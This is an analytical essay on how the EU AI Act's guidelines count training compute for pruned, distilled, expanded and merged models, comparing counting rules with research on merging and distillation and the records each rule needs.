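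The European Commission gives explicit counting rules only for weight initialisation, distillation and synthetic data, but expansion, pruning, quantisation and conversion to a mixture of experts also fit paragraph 121's wording on integrating existing weights. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office gave mixtures of experts as an example and told providers to include the compute used to train "the original models". The final text gives merging and averaging as examples instead, but nothing in it suggests that mixtures of experts are now exempt.

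The usual formula, 6PD, can understate the training compute of a pruned model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and then removes half the parameters. Applying 6PD to the remaining 50 billion would give 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but training those weights took the full 6 × 10^24.

A provider must count the forward passes that generated synthetic data, including those for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, as is true of text that a company collects from the web.

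That reason does not apply when a company generates and publishes the data itself, because the company knows where the data came from, but the exemption as written still covers this case. It's less clear whether the exemption applies if the company publishes the data only after training, because the guidelines do not specify when the data must be public.

A provider may also buy synthetic data or generate it with somebody else's model. The AI Office acknowledged in its draft guidelines that the provider might not know how much compute the generation took or how many outputs were rejected, and it allowed reasonable estimates with a documented method. The final guidelines contain no separate allowance for this, only the general 30 per cent margin of error.

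### The exemption for teachers

Under paragraph 122, providers need not count the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". This exempts only the teacher's training, so the student's training still counts in full. The forward passes that produce the teacher's outputs should usually count too. If the teacher generates non-public text, paragraph 120 directly includes those passes. If it only supplies probabilities for existing text, those probabilities are arguably synthetic data, and the passes contribute to the student's capabilities either way.

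The law firm DLA Piper wrote in a summary of the guidelines on the Technology's Legal Edge blog that distilled and quantised versions of a model above 10^23 FLOP must take the original's compute into account. This is a fair reading for quantisation, which keeps the original's weights, but it conflicts with the guidelines' text on distillation. Paragraph 122 excludes the teacher's training even from the broader count used for the 10^25 threshold. The narrower count used for the 10^23 threshold covers only updates "in the model", and training a teacher updates a different model.

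The summary is more defensible when a company distils its own model. In paragraph 23, the European Commission names distillation alongside merging and treats a provider's later work as part of the same model. A smaller version that a company distils from its flagship could therefore be the same model, and its compute count would then include the flagship's full count.

The opposing argument is that a lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, and a student trained from random weights on trillions of tokens has had its own run. Paragraph 122 also exempts the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the exemption should still apply when one company owns both models. Such a student is therefore better treated as a separate model. But if a company trains an existing model further on that model's own outputs, the original pre-training must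 still count, because it directly updated the weights the company releases.

### Merging and distilling the same two parents

Suppose two unrelated parent models each have 100 billion parameters and each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One developer merges them, for instance by using both as parts of a mixture of experts. Another uses them as teachers to train a 20-billion-parameter student from random weights on 8.3 trillion tokens. The student's training takes 10^24 FLOP.

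| | Merged model | Student trained partly on teachers' text | Student trained on teachers' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' training | 1.2 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Generating outputs | None | 2 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| New training | About 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| EU count | **1.2 × 10^25** | 1.02 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

In the middle column, the teachers together write 100 billion tokens of non-public text for the student. In the last column, both teachers process all 8.3 trillion training tokens, which takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. Even so, only the merged model is above 10^25 FLOP, although its developer may have done no training and the student's developer did a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

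It's also easier to identify the provider of the distilled model than that of the merge. The student is a new model that its developer trained, so the one-third test for modifications does not apply. Its training compute is well above the 10^23 FLOP that indicates a general-purpose model. For the merge, the developer's status depends on whether the second parent's training counts as part of the modification.

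The difference can also arise within a single technique. Suppose a developer prunes one of the parents to 50 billion parameters, then repairs it by training it on 100 billion tokens with the original as its teacher. The repair takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the teacher's forward passes take 2 × 10^22. The total is 6.05 × 10^24, which includes the original's 6 × 10^24 because the original supplied the weights, even though it was also the teacher. If the developer instead started a network of the same shape from random weights, the original's training would not count, but the student would need far more training to become useful.

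American rules have differed in how they treat teacher models. Under SB 53, a student trained from random weights isn't a modified version of its teacher. New York's lawmakers removed the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models before the act took effect. The withdrawn 2025 export rule would have added one parent's training compute to the student's in the example, for a total of at least 7 × 10^24 operations, if neither parent had been published and both had supplied a substantial share of the student's data.

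### Why teachers might deserve an exemption

The European Commission does not explain the exemption for teachers in its guidelines. One plausible reason is that teachers are harder to trace than the parents of a merged model. Someone who merges two models must have their weights, and others can sometimes identify the parents from the merged weights. A student contains no copy of its teacher's weights, and its developer may have used the teacher only through a paid service whose provider does not disclose the teacher's training compute. Many training sets also contain text from earlier models that people posted online, so a strict rule could require developers to count compute from a long list of unknown teachers for every new model.

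The difficulty of tracing teacher models is a better reason to exempt the compute of unknown teachers than that of known ones. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, and according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, they must disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and identify those models. A provider may therefore have to name a teacher even though it can leave that teacher's compute out of the count.

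The other reason is that no weights pass from teacher to student. A merged model is built from its parents' trained weights, but a student gains its abilities through its own training run, which counts toward the threshold. Adding the teacher's compute would treat a small student as if it contained everything the teacher had learned.

A student model can gain its teacher's capabilities without inheriting its weights. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues that developers should count the training of their own teacher models. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs were used to improve V3. The paper warns that if a law adopted such narrow accounting, developers would have a reason to move costs and compute into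 exempt activities. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and specialised smaller models improve.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would not count the compute used to train every teacher model, however. It exempts models and data that a developer obtains free from others, partly because their compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can already use them. It suggests that regulators might still count resources the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and exclude the compute already used to train it.

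This approach treats merging and distillation more consistently than the EU's rules do. If the developer trained both parents itself as part of the project, the count is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the merged model and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the student, plus the compute for generating the outputs the student trains on. If the developer downloaded both parents from other companies, their training is exempt for both techniques, so even a merge of two very powerful models would have a count near zero.

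Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it private and sells only a student that falls below. Whether the AI Act covers the teacher depends on whether it is on the market. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Generating training data for a student that is sold could plausibly meet that description. The company would then have duties for the teacher itself, and the student's low compute count would matter less.

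### How much compute reuse saves

If distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with much less compute, a threshold designed for ordinary training will miss some capable students. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. They inferred the figure for distillation largely from the relative sizes of students and teachers:

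- Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT
- DistilBERT is 40 per cent smaller than BERT

They also cited two related methods from reinforcement learning. In one, a program that learned from existing teacher models needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch. In the other, reusing earlier training cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the previous model, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it.

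A student model being smaller than its teacher is weak evidence that distillation saves compute. By the 6PD formula, a student a tenth as large as its teacher uses a tenth of the compute when trained on the same number of tokens, even if it learns nothing from the teacher. A better test compares the student with an equally capable model trained without a teacher. In the one such comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos include, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings.

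If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, the student in the example, trained with 10^24 FLOP, performs like an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10^25. With a factor of ten, it performs like a model at the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first would regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold, but it would not cover the student in the example because both of its teachers are below the threshold. The second would divide the threshold by the factor by which reuse reduces training compute, which in the EU would give 10^24 FLOP for models that reuse others. The student would be just above that figure if the compute used to generate the teachers' text were counted.

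*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that predicts a student model's loss from its size, its training data and its teacher's loss. The formula is based on experiments with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, distillation achieved a lower loss than ordinary training only up to a point that depended on the student's size. With enough data or compute, it could not improve on ordinary training.

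Distillation also saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Busbridge and colleagues recommended training the student in the ordinary way if the developer would have to train a teacher just for that student. The saving therefore comes from using a teacher that somebody has already trained, and the EU exemption leaves out the compute used to train it.

These results do not justify adding the teacher's full compute to the student's count. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so an inefficiently trained teacher would raise the student's count without making the student better. Past a certain point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well. A rule that added the teacher's compute would give that worse student a higher count.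 Testing the student would avoid both problems but, unlike counting compute, could not show before training whether the law applies.

### How much compute expansion saves

For expansion, Pistillo and Villalobos give a range of 20 to 76 per cent for savings in training compute, taken from several studies that compared enlarged models with models of the same size trained from scratch. One study reported savings of 44.7 per cent for BERT-Base and 22.5 per cent for GPT2-Medium. Another reported 39.2 per cent for BERT-Base, 59.9 per cent for GPT-Base and 76.4 per cent for DeiT-B, which is an image classifier rather than a language model. All of these models have fewer than half a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the savings would be similar near 10^25 FLOP. The earlier warning about experiments not designed to measure savings also applies.

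The EU rule counts the smaller model's training as well as the training after expansion, but it doesn't adjust for the compute that expansion saves. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10^24 FLOP, enlarges it and trains it with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If expansion halved the compute needed, the model would perform like one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its counted total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

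Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for enlarged models, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. Either figure would cover this model, but a fixed reduction would also cover some much weaker ones. An enlarged model with a count of 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a saving of only 20 per cent performs like an ordinary model of about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the existing threshold for presuming systemic risk.

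## Whether summed compute predicts what a merged model can do

The summed compute of two parent models is an accurate record of past training, but it is a good guide to a merged model's abilities only if merging produces a model roughly as capable as one trained in a single run with their combined compute. Researchers have compared merged models with their parents, and sometimes with a jointly trained model, at sizes from 125 million to 200 billion parameters. The results depend largely on how closely the parents are related.

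### Averaging models trained for the same task

Merging became popular in 2022, when Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups". They fine-tuned one pre-trained image model many times on the same task with different settings, then averaged the resulting models. *LiNeS* (2024) reports that a soup of all the models reached 79.99 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. A "greedy" soup, which adds a model only if it improves the averaged model's performance on held-out data, reached 81.01 per cent with fewer parent models and therefore less summed compute.

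Some of the benefit of merging is possible with only one parent model. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes MonoSoup, a method that adjusts the weights of a single fine-tuned model. Without compute from any other parent, it raised one model's accuracy on data unlike its training set from 36.7 to 44.2 per cent, though that model had the most room to improve.

Similar averaging works for language models. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes three short training runs from one checkpoint of a small model, on a mixture of about 6 billion tokens. The runs differed only in data order and learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The averaged model solved 68.4 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and beat all three individual runs. Each run took only about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP if it covered the full mixture, but the sum-of-parents rule would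 count the model's whole pre-training three times.

Checkpoints from a single training run are even more closely related. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, ByteDance Seed (2025) averaged checkpoints of models with up to 200 billion parameters. Averaging raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 61.6.

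Those gains partly reflect a weak baseline. The unmerged checkpoints came from the middle stage of training, when the learning rate is constant. Developers usually finish a run by lowering the rate, which also improves the scores. ByteDance Seed continued one run in two ways, with a constant rate and with a falling rate, for 250 billion tokens each. The averaged constant-rate checkpoints scored higher at first, but later they only matched the falling-rate model.

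The averaged model is therefore about as good as a properly finished run of the same length, and the each-run-once rule treats it as one. The actual run had covered 1.65 trillion tokens by the end. Under the sum-of-parents rule, averaging ten checkpoints spaced 8 billion tokens apart, the usual settings for a model of this size, would give a total nearly ten times the training that took place.

### Combining parents with different skills

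A merged model can gain more when its parents learned different things. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, merged such parents to build a model with 111 billion parameters, described in *Command A* (2025). Separate teams started from one general instruction-following model and trained specialists in areas such as code, safety and languages. Cohere merged the specialists after supervised fine-tuning, trained new specialists from the merged model on human preferences, and merged those too. It used plain weighted averages, having found no significant benefit from more complex methods.

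The merged model scored on average 1.8 per cent below the specialists in their own areas, and most scores were within 2.5 per cent of the best specialist's. The largest drop was in code. A small amount of further training at a low learning rate brought many scores up to the specialists' level or above it. The merge had thus combined skills that the parent models already had.

Suppose each of the two stages had six specialists. The sum-of-parents rule would count the shared starting model 36 times, although the final model is only about as good at each skill as one specialist. The each-run-once rule would count the starting model once and add the twelve specialist runs.

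Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested merging more systematically in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, using Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 billion to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned specialist models for eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, and merged two, four, six or eight at a time by four methods. They scored each merged model relative to the specialists, with 1 meaning that it matched them on their own tasks.

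The quality of the starting model strongly affected how well merged models kept their parents' skills. Merging two 8-billion-parameter specialists made from the ordinary PaLM-2 gave a score of 0.66, and merging eight gave 0.39. With specialists made from a version already trained to follow instructions, the scores were 0.91 and 0.86. Instruction training is normally a small part of a model's total compute, so merges with nearly the same compute count can differ by more than a factor of two on this measure.

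On tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, merges of eight specialists from the large instruction-tuned models outperformed a single model trained on all eight kinds of task together. Yadav and colleagues suggest that averaging removes some of the noise that each specialist picks up. A merge can also do well on a task that needs two parents' skills at once, as did the merge that Sakana AI found by evolutionary search, which combined Japanese and mathematics. Most merges of sibling models mostly collect existing skills, but these results mean that a regulator could not rely on a merged model being no more capable than its parents.

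A regulator also could not assume that the parents' skills survive merging. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) compares parents trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with parents trained by reinforcement learning. Merging with TIES lowered instruction-following scores by 17.7 to 35.6 per cent for the parents trained by supervised fine-tuning. For those trained by reinforcement learning, the change was between −4.6 and +0.4 per cent.

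The merging method can matter just as much. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports a success rate of 0 per cent on the multi-turn part of a tool-use test for merges made with TIES and with DARE. DARE drops a random part of each parent's changes. The paper's own method, which selects the parents and weights their average, did not have this problem. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) gives examples of merges that failed to reproduce the original specialists' correct mathematical answers and appropriate refusals. A merged model can therefore be both less capable and less safe than its parents.

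None of the four rules distinguishes a merge that kept its parents' skills from one that lost them. For successful merges of siblings, the each-run-once rule fits best, because it counts the shared base once and includes the training behind every added skill. The largest-parent rule leaves out all but one of the specialists' runs. When each run uses 1 per cent of the base's compute, omitting them hardly changes the total, even if they supplied most of the merged model's useful skills.

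### How gains shrink as developers add parents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how much each additional parent helps. They fine-tuned specialists in nine fields, including algebra, physics and programming, from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They then made 10,866 merges and measured the loss on text from those fields. For a base model with N parameters and k merged specialists, the average loss closely followed this formula:

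L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L∞(N) is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however many specialists are merged. A(N) sets how far above the floor the loss is when only a few specialists are merged, and b is a small correction. Larger models have a lower floor, so their loss is lower for any number of specialists.

The formula follows from averaging. Each specialist differs from the base model by a change that all the specialists share plus a deviation of its own. Averaging k specialists keeps the shared change and partly cancels the deviations, so their remaining variance falls in proportion to 1/k. Near the base model, the extra loss from these deviations is roughly proportional to their variance, so it falls at about the same rate. Once the deviations have mostly cancelled, adding another specialist improves the merged model very little.

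In the median case, merging five specialists achieved at least 85 per cent of the improvement gained by going from one specialist to nine, and merging six achieved at least 90 per cent. The table shows those shares alongside the compute counts for parents fine-tuned from the 5 × 10^24 FLOP base in the earlier examples, where each fine-tune adds 1 per cent to the base's compute.

| Parents | Share of improvement | Sum-of-parents | Each-run-once | Largest-parent |
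|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.05 × 10^24 | 5.05 × 10^24 | 5.05 × 10^24 |
| 5 | at least 85% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.25 × 10^24 | 5.05 × 10^24 |
| 6 | at least 90% | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 5.05 × 10^24 |
| 9 | 100% | 4.5 × 10^25 | 5.45 × 10^24 | 5.05 × 10^24 |

Going from five parents to nine adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the sum-of-parents total, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but accounts for at most 15 per cent of the improvement. The each-run-once total also rises linearly while the gains level off, but the increase is usually too small to matter. The largest-parent total stays flat, and the model's performance is also nearly flat after the first few parents.

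Benchmark scores can level off even sooner than the loss. When Wang and colleagues merged specialists made from two Llama models, most of the benchmark gain came from the first three specialists. Their formula describes an average over many possible choices of parent models, so a well-chosen pair can do better than five chosen carelessly.

### Merging unrelated parents

In the earlier example of two unrelated parents, the each-run-once and sum-of-parents rules both put the merged model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But an ordinary average of the parents' weights would probably produce a useless model, and *Soup-of-Experts* (2025) treats a shared base as a requirement for merging.

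In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues provide direct evidence from eight language models that they trained on different kinds of text and then merged by averaging their weights. They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their working models scored between about 13 and 25. When the eight started from identical random weights but had no shared early training, the averaged model scored in the thousands. The models also needed a period of shared training before they separated.

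Yadav and colleagues note that aligning the networks' units before averaging sometimes helps. Further training is another remedy, particularly for stacks and mixtures of experts.

When a merge fails, every rule except new-training-only gives a total that greatly overstates the model's abilities. New-training-only gives zero, which is right only by accident, because it also gives zero for a very good merge. These errors matter little in practice because people seldom release a model that produces nonsense. A working merge of unrelated models has usually had further training, which all four rules count. But that training may be small compared with the parents' runs, so the total still depends mainly on whether the rule includes those runs.

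### Large runs split into branches

Sometimes a developer plans a merge from the start. It trains one model for a while, makes several copies, trains each copy on different data, and then combines them. The copies don't need to exchange updates during training, so they can be trained on different computers at different times. They are all part of one project, and leaving out their compute would miss much of the training.

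Li and colleagues compared this method with training one model on all the data for the same number of steps. In the largest version, each model had 1.3 billion parameters, and half of the training came before the split into eight branches. On the kinds of text used in training, the single model had a perplexity of 14.2. A weighted average of the branches reached 13.4, and keeping all eight models and combining their predictions reached 13.0.

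However, Li and colleagues chose new weights for each kind of text, favouring the branches that suited it, so their weighted average is not quite a single merged model. An average with equal weights scored 18.0, worse than the jointly trained model. The experiment shows that branches can hold as much useful learning as a joint run, but one fixed average may not preserve it.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by training the combined model further. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They then joined these with the original model in a mixture of experts, averaged the weights that the experts share, and trained the result on another 80 billion tokens.

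The combined model averaged 47.9 across a range of tests, compared with 44.5 for a single model trained on the same data and 40.7 for the original Llama-2 7B. Part of the advantage came from size, because the combined model is a mixture that uses about 11 billion parameters for each token. A similar mixture trained on the same data without separate branches scored 46.3, so branching accounts for perhaps 1.6 points.

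Training Llama-2 7B on its 2 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. The three branches took another 1.9 × 10^22, and the final stage took 5.3 × 10^21. The table treats the four combined models as parents.

| Rule | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New-training-only | Final stage | 5.3 × 10^21 |
| Largest-parent | Llama-2, code branch and final stage | 9.8 × 10^22 |
| Each-run-once | Every stage once | **1.08 × 10^23** |
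| Sum-of-parents | Llama-2 four times, every other stage once | **3.6 × 10^23** |

The totals in bold are above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The single model trained on the same data took 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP in all, so the rule that counts each run once gives almost the same total for the split and joint versions. The largest-parent rule, which the study for the Joint Research Centre recommended for mixtures of experts, leaves out the mathematics and Wikipedia branches.

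The omission can be much larger. Li and colleagues found that averaging worked best when about 60 to 70 per cent of the training came before the split. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with 60 per cent before the split and the rest divided equally among eight branches. Under the largest-parent rule, the total is 7.8 × 10^24, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 even though the project exceeded it. Under the sum-of-parents rule, the total is 6.2 × 10^25. Only the each-run-once rule gives the actual figure of 1.2 × 10^25.

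Recent work suggests that branching can be useful late in training, when extending a single run no longer helps. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained branches of a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active for each token. The branches used the same kind of data but differed in details such as data order or learning rate. They averaged the best checkpoints within each branch and then averaged the branches.

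With the same total number of tokens, the merged branches averaged 68.72 across the tests, compared with 68.55 for the best average of checkpoints from a single run. Merging three full-length branches, with about three times the training, raised the score to 68.96. In a separate comparison, two branches reached 68.79 and five reached 69.08. The extra training therefore raised scores, but five long runs scored only 0.29 points higher than two.

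Merging does not always match joint training. In preliminary experiments, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for the same compute, training one model on new data generally worked better than training a separate model on each dataset and merging them with TIES. But *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that tried to train one model by reinforcement learning on several tasks at once, which consistently made it worse at following instructions. The company merged three separately trained specialist models instead.

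These experiments support the each-run-once rule as a rough guide when the parents share substantial early training and the developer merges them competently. Under those conditions, models with equal totals tend to have broadly similar abilities, though the merged model is sometimes more capable and sometimes less. The experiments give no comparable support to the sum-of-parents rule, which counts a shared base once for each parent even though every copy contains the same learning.

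### Compute as a proxy for risk

Even a perfect count of training compute may not reliably predict a model's risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She concluded that thresholds fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

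Part of the argument is that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed amount of compute gradually comes to represent greater ability. Another part is that developers can improve a model after training without changing its training count, for example by letting it reason at length, generate many answers and keep the best, or look up documents. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that models below a threshold might perform like models above it if someone runs them with enough compute. It adds that older models often reach a point where running them with more compute brings little benefit.

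Merged models strengthen Hooker's objection. Depending on the merging method, the same parent models can produce a good model or one that fails completely at a task, yet the compute count is identical. Distillation and expansion also let developers reach a given ability with less counted compute. Some changes to a model's weights, such as edits that make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, take almost no compute, and no counting rule detects them.

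Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler, who proposed the compute threshold only as an initial filter, think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better, because the two serve different purposes. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise describe compute thresholds as a way to pre-select models for closer attention, including capability evaluations and incident monitoring. Using a threshold this way does not require believing that a model just above it is dangerous or that one just below it is safe.

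This reply works well for merges whose capabilities the count overstates. A regulator can test a failed merge of two large models and quickly find that it is harmless. But testing takes work. Cohere tracked about 500 measures while building Command A and found that evaluating the candidates, not merging them, was the bottleneck. A first filter that takes little effort is therefore useful, because nobody could thoroughly test every published merge.

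The reply is weaker in two respects. If the filter misses a capable merge because its compute falls below the threshold, the model may never be evaluated unless the law provides another route, such as the European Commission's power to designate models. Under the AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP also brings legal duties before the Commission has evaluated the model, so an inflated count can impose those duties even if tests later show that the model is unremarkable.

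The filter may also select too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and warns that such numbers could strain regulators. A rule that counted a shared base model's compute more than once would add ordinary merges to these totals, including many that barely differ from their parents.

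## Proposed counting rules and the records they need

Any rule that counts earlier training requires compute figures for the parent models. A company that merges its own models can look these up, but someone who merges downloaded models depends on what other developers have published. Some proposals would reduce the need for these records by ignoring small training runs, testing the finished model, or tying duties to the company rather than the model.

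### What a person merging downloaded models can find out

The model card, the page on which a developer describes a published model, is the obvious place to start. On Hugging Face, the card has a field for one or more parent models and another for the model's relation to them, such as merge or fine-tune. Mergekit, a widely used merging program, generates a card that lists the parents, the method and the proportions. But developers can leave the Hugging Face fields empty, and more than 60 per cent of models on the site have no parent listed, though some of these are base models, which have no parents.

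Training compute is harder to find. Hugging Face's suggested template has optional fields for hardware type and hours used, which would allow a rough estimate. Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report training compute, and that those who do often don't explain their method. If the card gives the number of parameters and training tokens, the 6PD formula provides an estimate. Epoch AI publishes estimates for many well-known models, but probably not for a hobbyist's fine-tuned model.

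The European authorities can obtain more, because the technical documentation that providers keep for them covers training time and energy consumption as well as compute. Providers do not have to share this documentation with people who merge their models, and many downloaded parent models may have no official figure because of the open-source exemption.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose and posed systemic risk. It also expected them to have drafted their documentation and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their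 Article 55 duties, which include model evaluation and incident reporting.

It is unclear whether any question concerned training compute or derivative models. A provider normally needs a compute estimate to check for systemic risk, so the subject may have come up indirectly. The Office can send such requests only to providers it knows about, so they are a poor way to learn about merges that individuals publish.

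### How errors in the parents' figures carry over

Suppose someone merges two unrelated parents of equal size, and the estimate for each has a typical error of 30 per cent. The typical error in the sum is about 21 per cent, because an overestimate of one parent often offsets an underestimate of the other. With ten such parents, it is about 9.5 per cent. This holds only if the errors are independent. If someone makes the same wrong assumption about chip speed for every parent, the errors don't cancel and the total is also 30 per cent off.

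Siblings benefit much less from this effect because one run makes up most of their total. With a 5 × 10^24 FLOP base and two fine-tuning runs of 1 per cent each, the typical error in a total that counts each run once is still about 29 per cent.

A bigger problem arises when developers publish only cumulative totals. In the first worked example, the base took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each parent's total is 6 × 10^24. Adding the parents' totals and subtracting the base, so that it is counted only once, gives 7 × 10^24. If the true figures are 30 per cent higher for both parents and 30 per cent lower for the base, the merged model's total is (7.8 + 7.8 − 3.5) × 10^24 = 12.1 × 10^24, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

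If the base run and the two fine-tuning runs have separate figures, the same 30 per cent error gives a total of at most 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A useful lineage record would therefore list each training run's compute, estimation method and starting models, and show whether two parent models share a run.

Outside estimates can be much less accurate. If two unrelated parents are each estimated at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the merged total could be anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An unlisted parent can also cause a large error, since leaving out one of these two would halve the total.

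Erben and colleagues recommend that providers estimate compute twice, once from hardware use and once from the model's size and data. For 23 models with enough published information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study's main text proposes the geometric mean of the two estimates, but its annex proposes the harmonic mean. The choice could matter near a threshold. For example, estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 have a geometric mean just above 10^25 and a harmonic mean just below it.

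Someone who merges downloaded models can rarely provide both estimates, because only the original developers have the hardware records. The study also suggests that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check suits merges better, because a capable merge would stand out if its maker counted only new training.

### Leaving out small training runs

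Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the order count it only if it used more than 15 per cent of the original compute. They based the figure on the finding that 14.4 per cent more compute lowers a model's loss by about 2 per cent. If loss falls as a fixed power of compute, these figures imply an exponent of about −0.15, so doubling the compute would lower the loss by about 10 per cent.

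The rule's effect on a merge depends on whether the limit applies to each parent or to all the fine-tuning together. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and two developers each fine-tune it using 10 per cent of that amount. If the limit applied to each parent, neither fine-tuning run would count and the merged model would stay at 9 × 10^25. If it applied to the combined 20 per cent, both runs would count and the merged model would reach 1.08 × 10^26, above the American threshold. The combined total is the better test, because the merged model contains the results of both runs.

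The 14.4 per cent finding is about general performance, but people usually fine-tune a model to improve something specific. Pistillo and Villalobos give three families of fine-tuned models as examples: Bloomz, Flan and Minerva. Fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the original compute in every case, so none of it would count under their rule. Yet they acknowledge that fine-tuning can significantly affect performance on narrow tasks. The EU and California have no such minimum for fine-tuning.

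Erben and colleagues suggest a similar cut-off for the EU. Unless the regulator asked, providers would not have to track in detail any operations that together used less than 20 per cent of a model's total training compute. The 20 per cent figure is roughly the difference that remains between the two estimation methods after averaging. If the cut-off covered the parents' fine-tuning, a developer could merge up to 24 models, each fine-tuned with 1 per cent of the base model's compute, and report only the base model's compute.

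Leaving small training runs out of the compute estimate would save a lot of paperwork and barely change the total. But those runs may have supplied most of the merged model's useful skills, as with Cohere's specialists. A sensible compromise would be to let developers omit small runs from the estimate but require them to list every parent model.

### Measuring how much a merge changes a model

Erben and colleagues' study is one of six external studies that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published in October 2025 to inform how the EU applies its rules on general-purpose models. Another, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), considers when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. Neither study represents the Commission's position.

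Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the capabilities of the original and modified models. A tester would score both models in four broad areas: attention, comprehension and expression, abstraction and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences in their scores. One advantage is that successive changes in the same direction add up. If a developer makes three merges that each raise one score by a point, the final model is three points from the first.

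The method assumes a single original model, and the study's open-ended list of modifications does not include merging. Suppose a mathematics model scores 3, 3, 3 and 5 in the four areas, a Japanese model scores 3, 4, 3 and 3, and their merge scores 3, 4, 3 and 5. The merge is one point away from the mathematics model and two from the Japanese one. With a threshold of 1.5, it would be new compared with the Japanese model but not the mathematics model. The study leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

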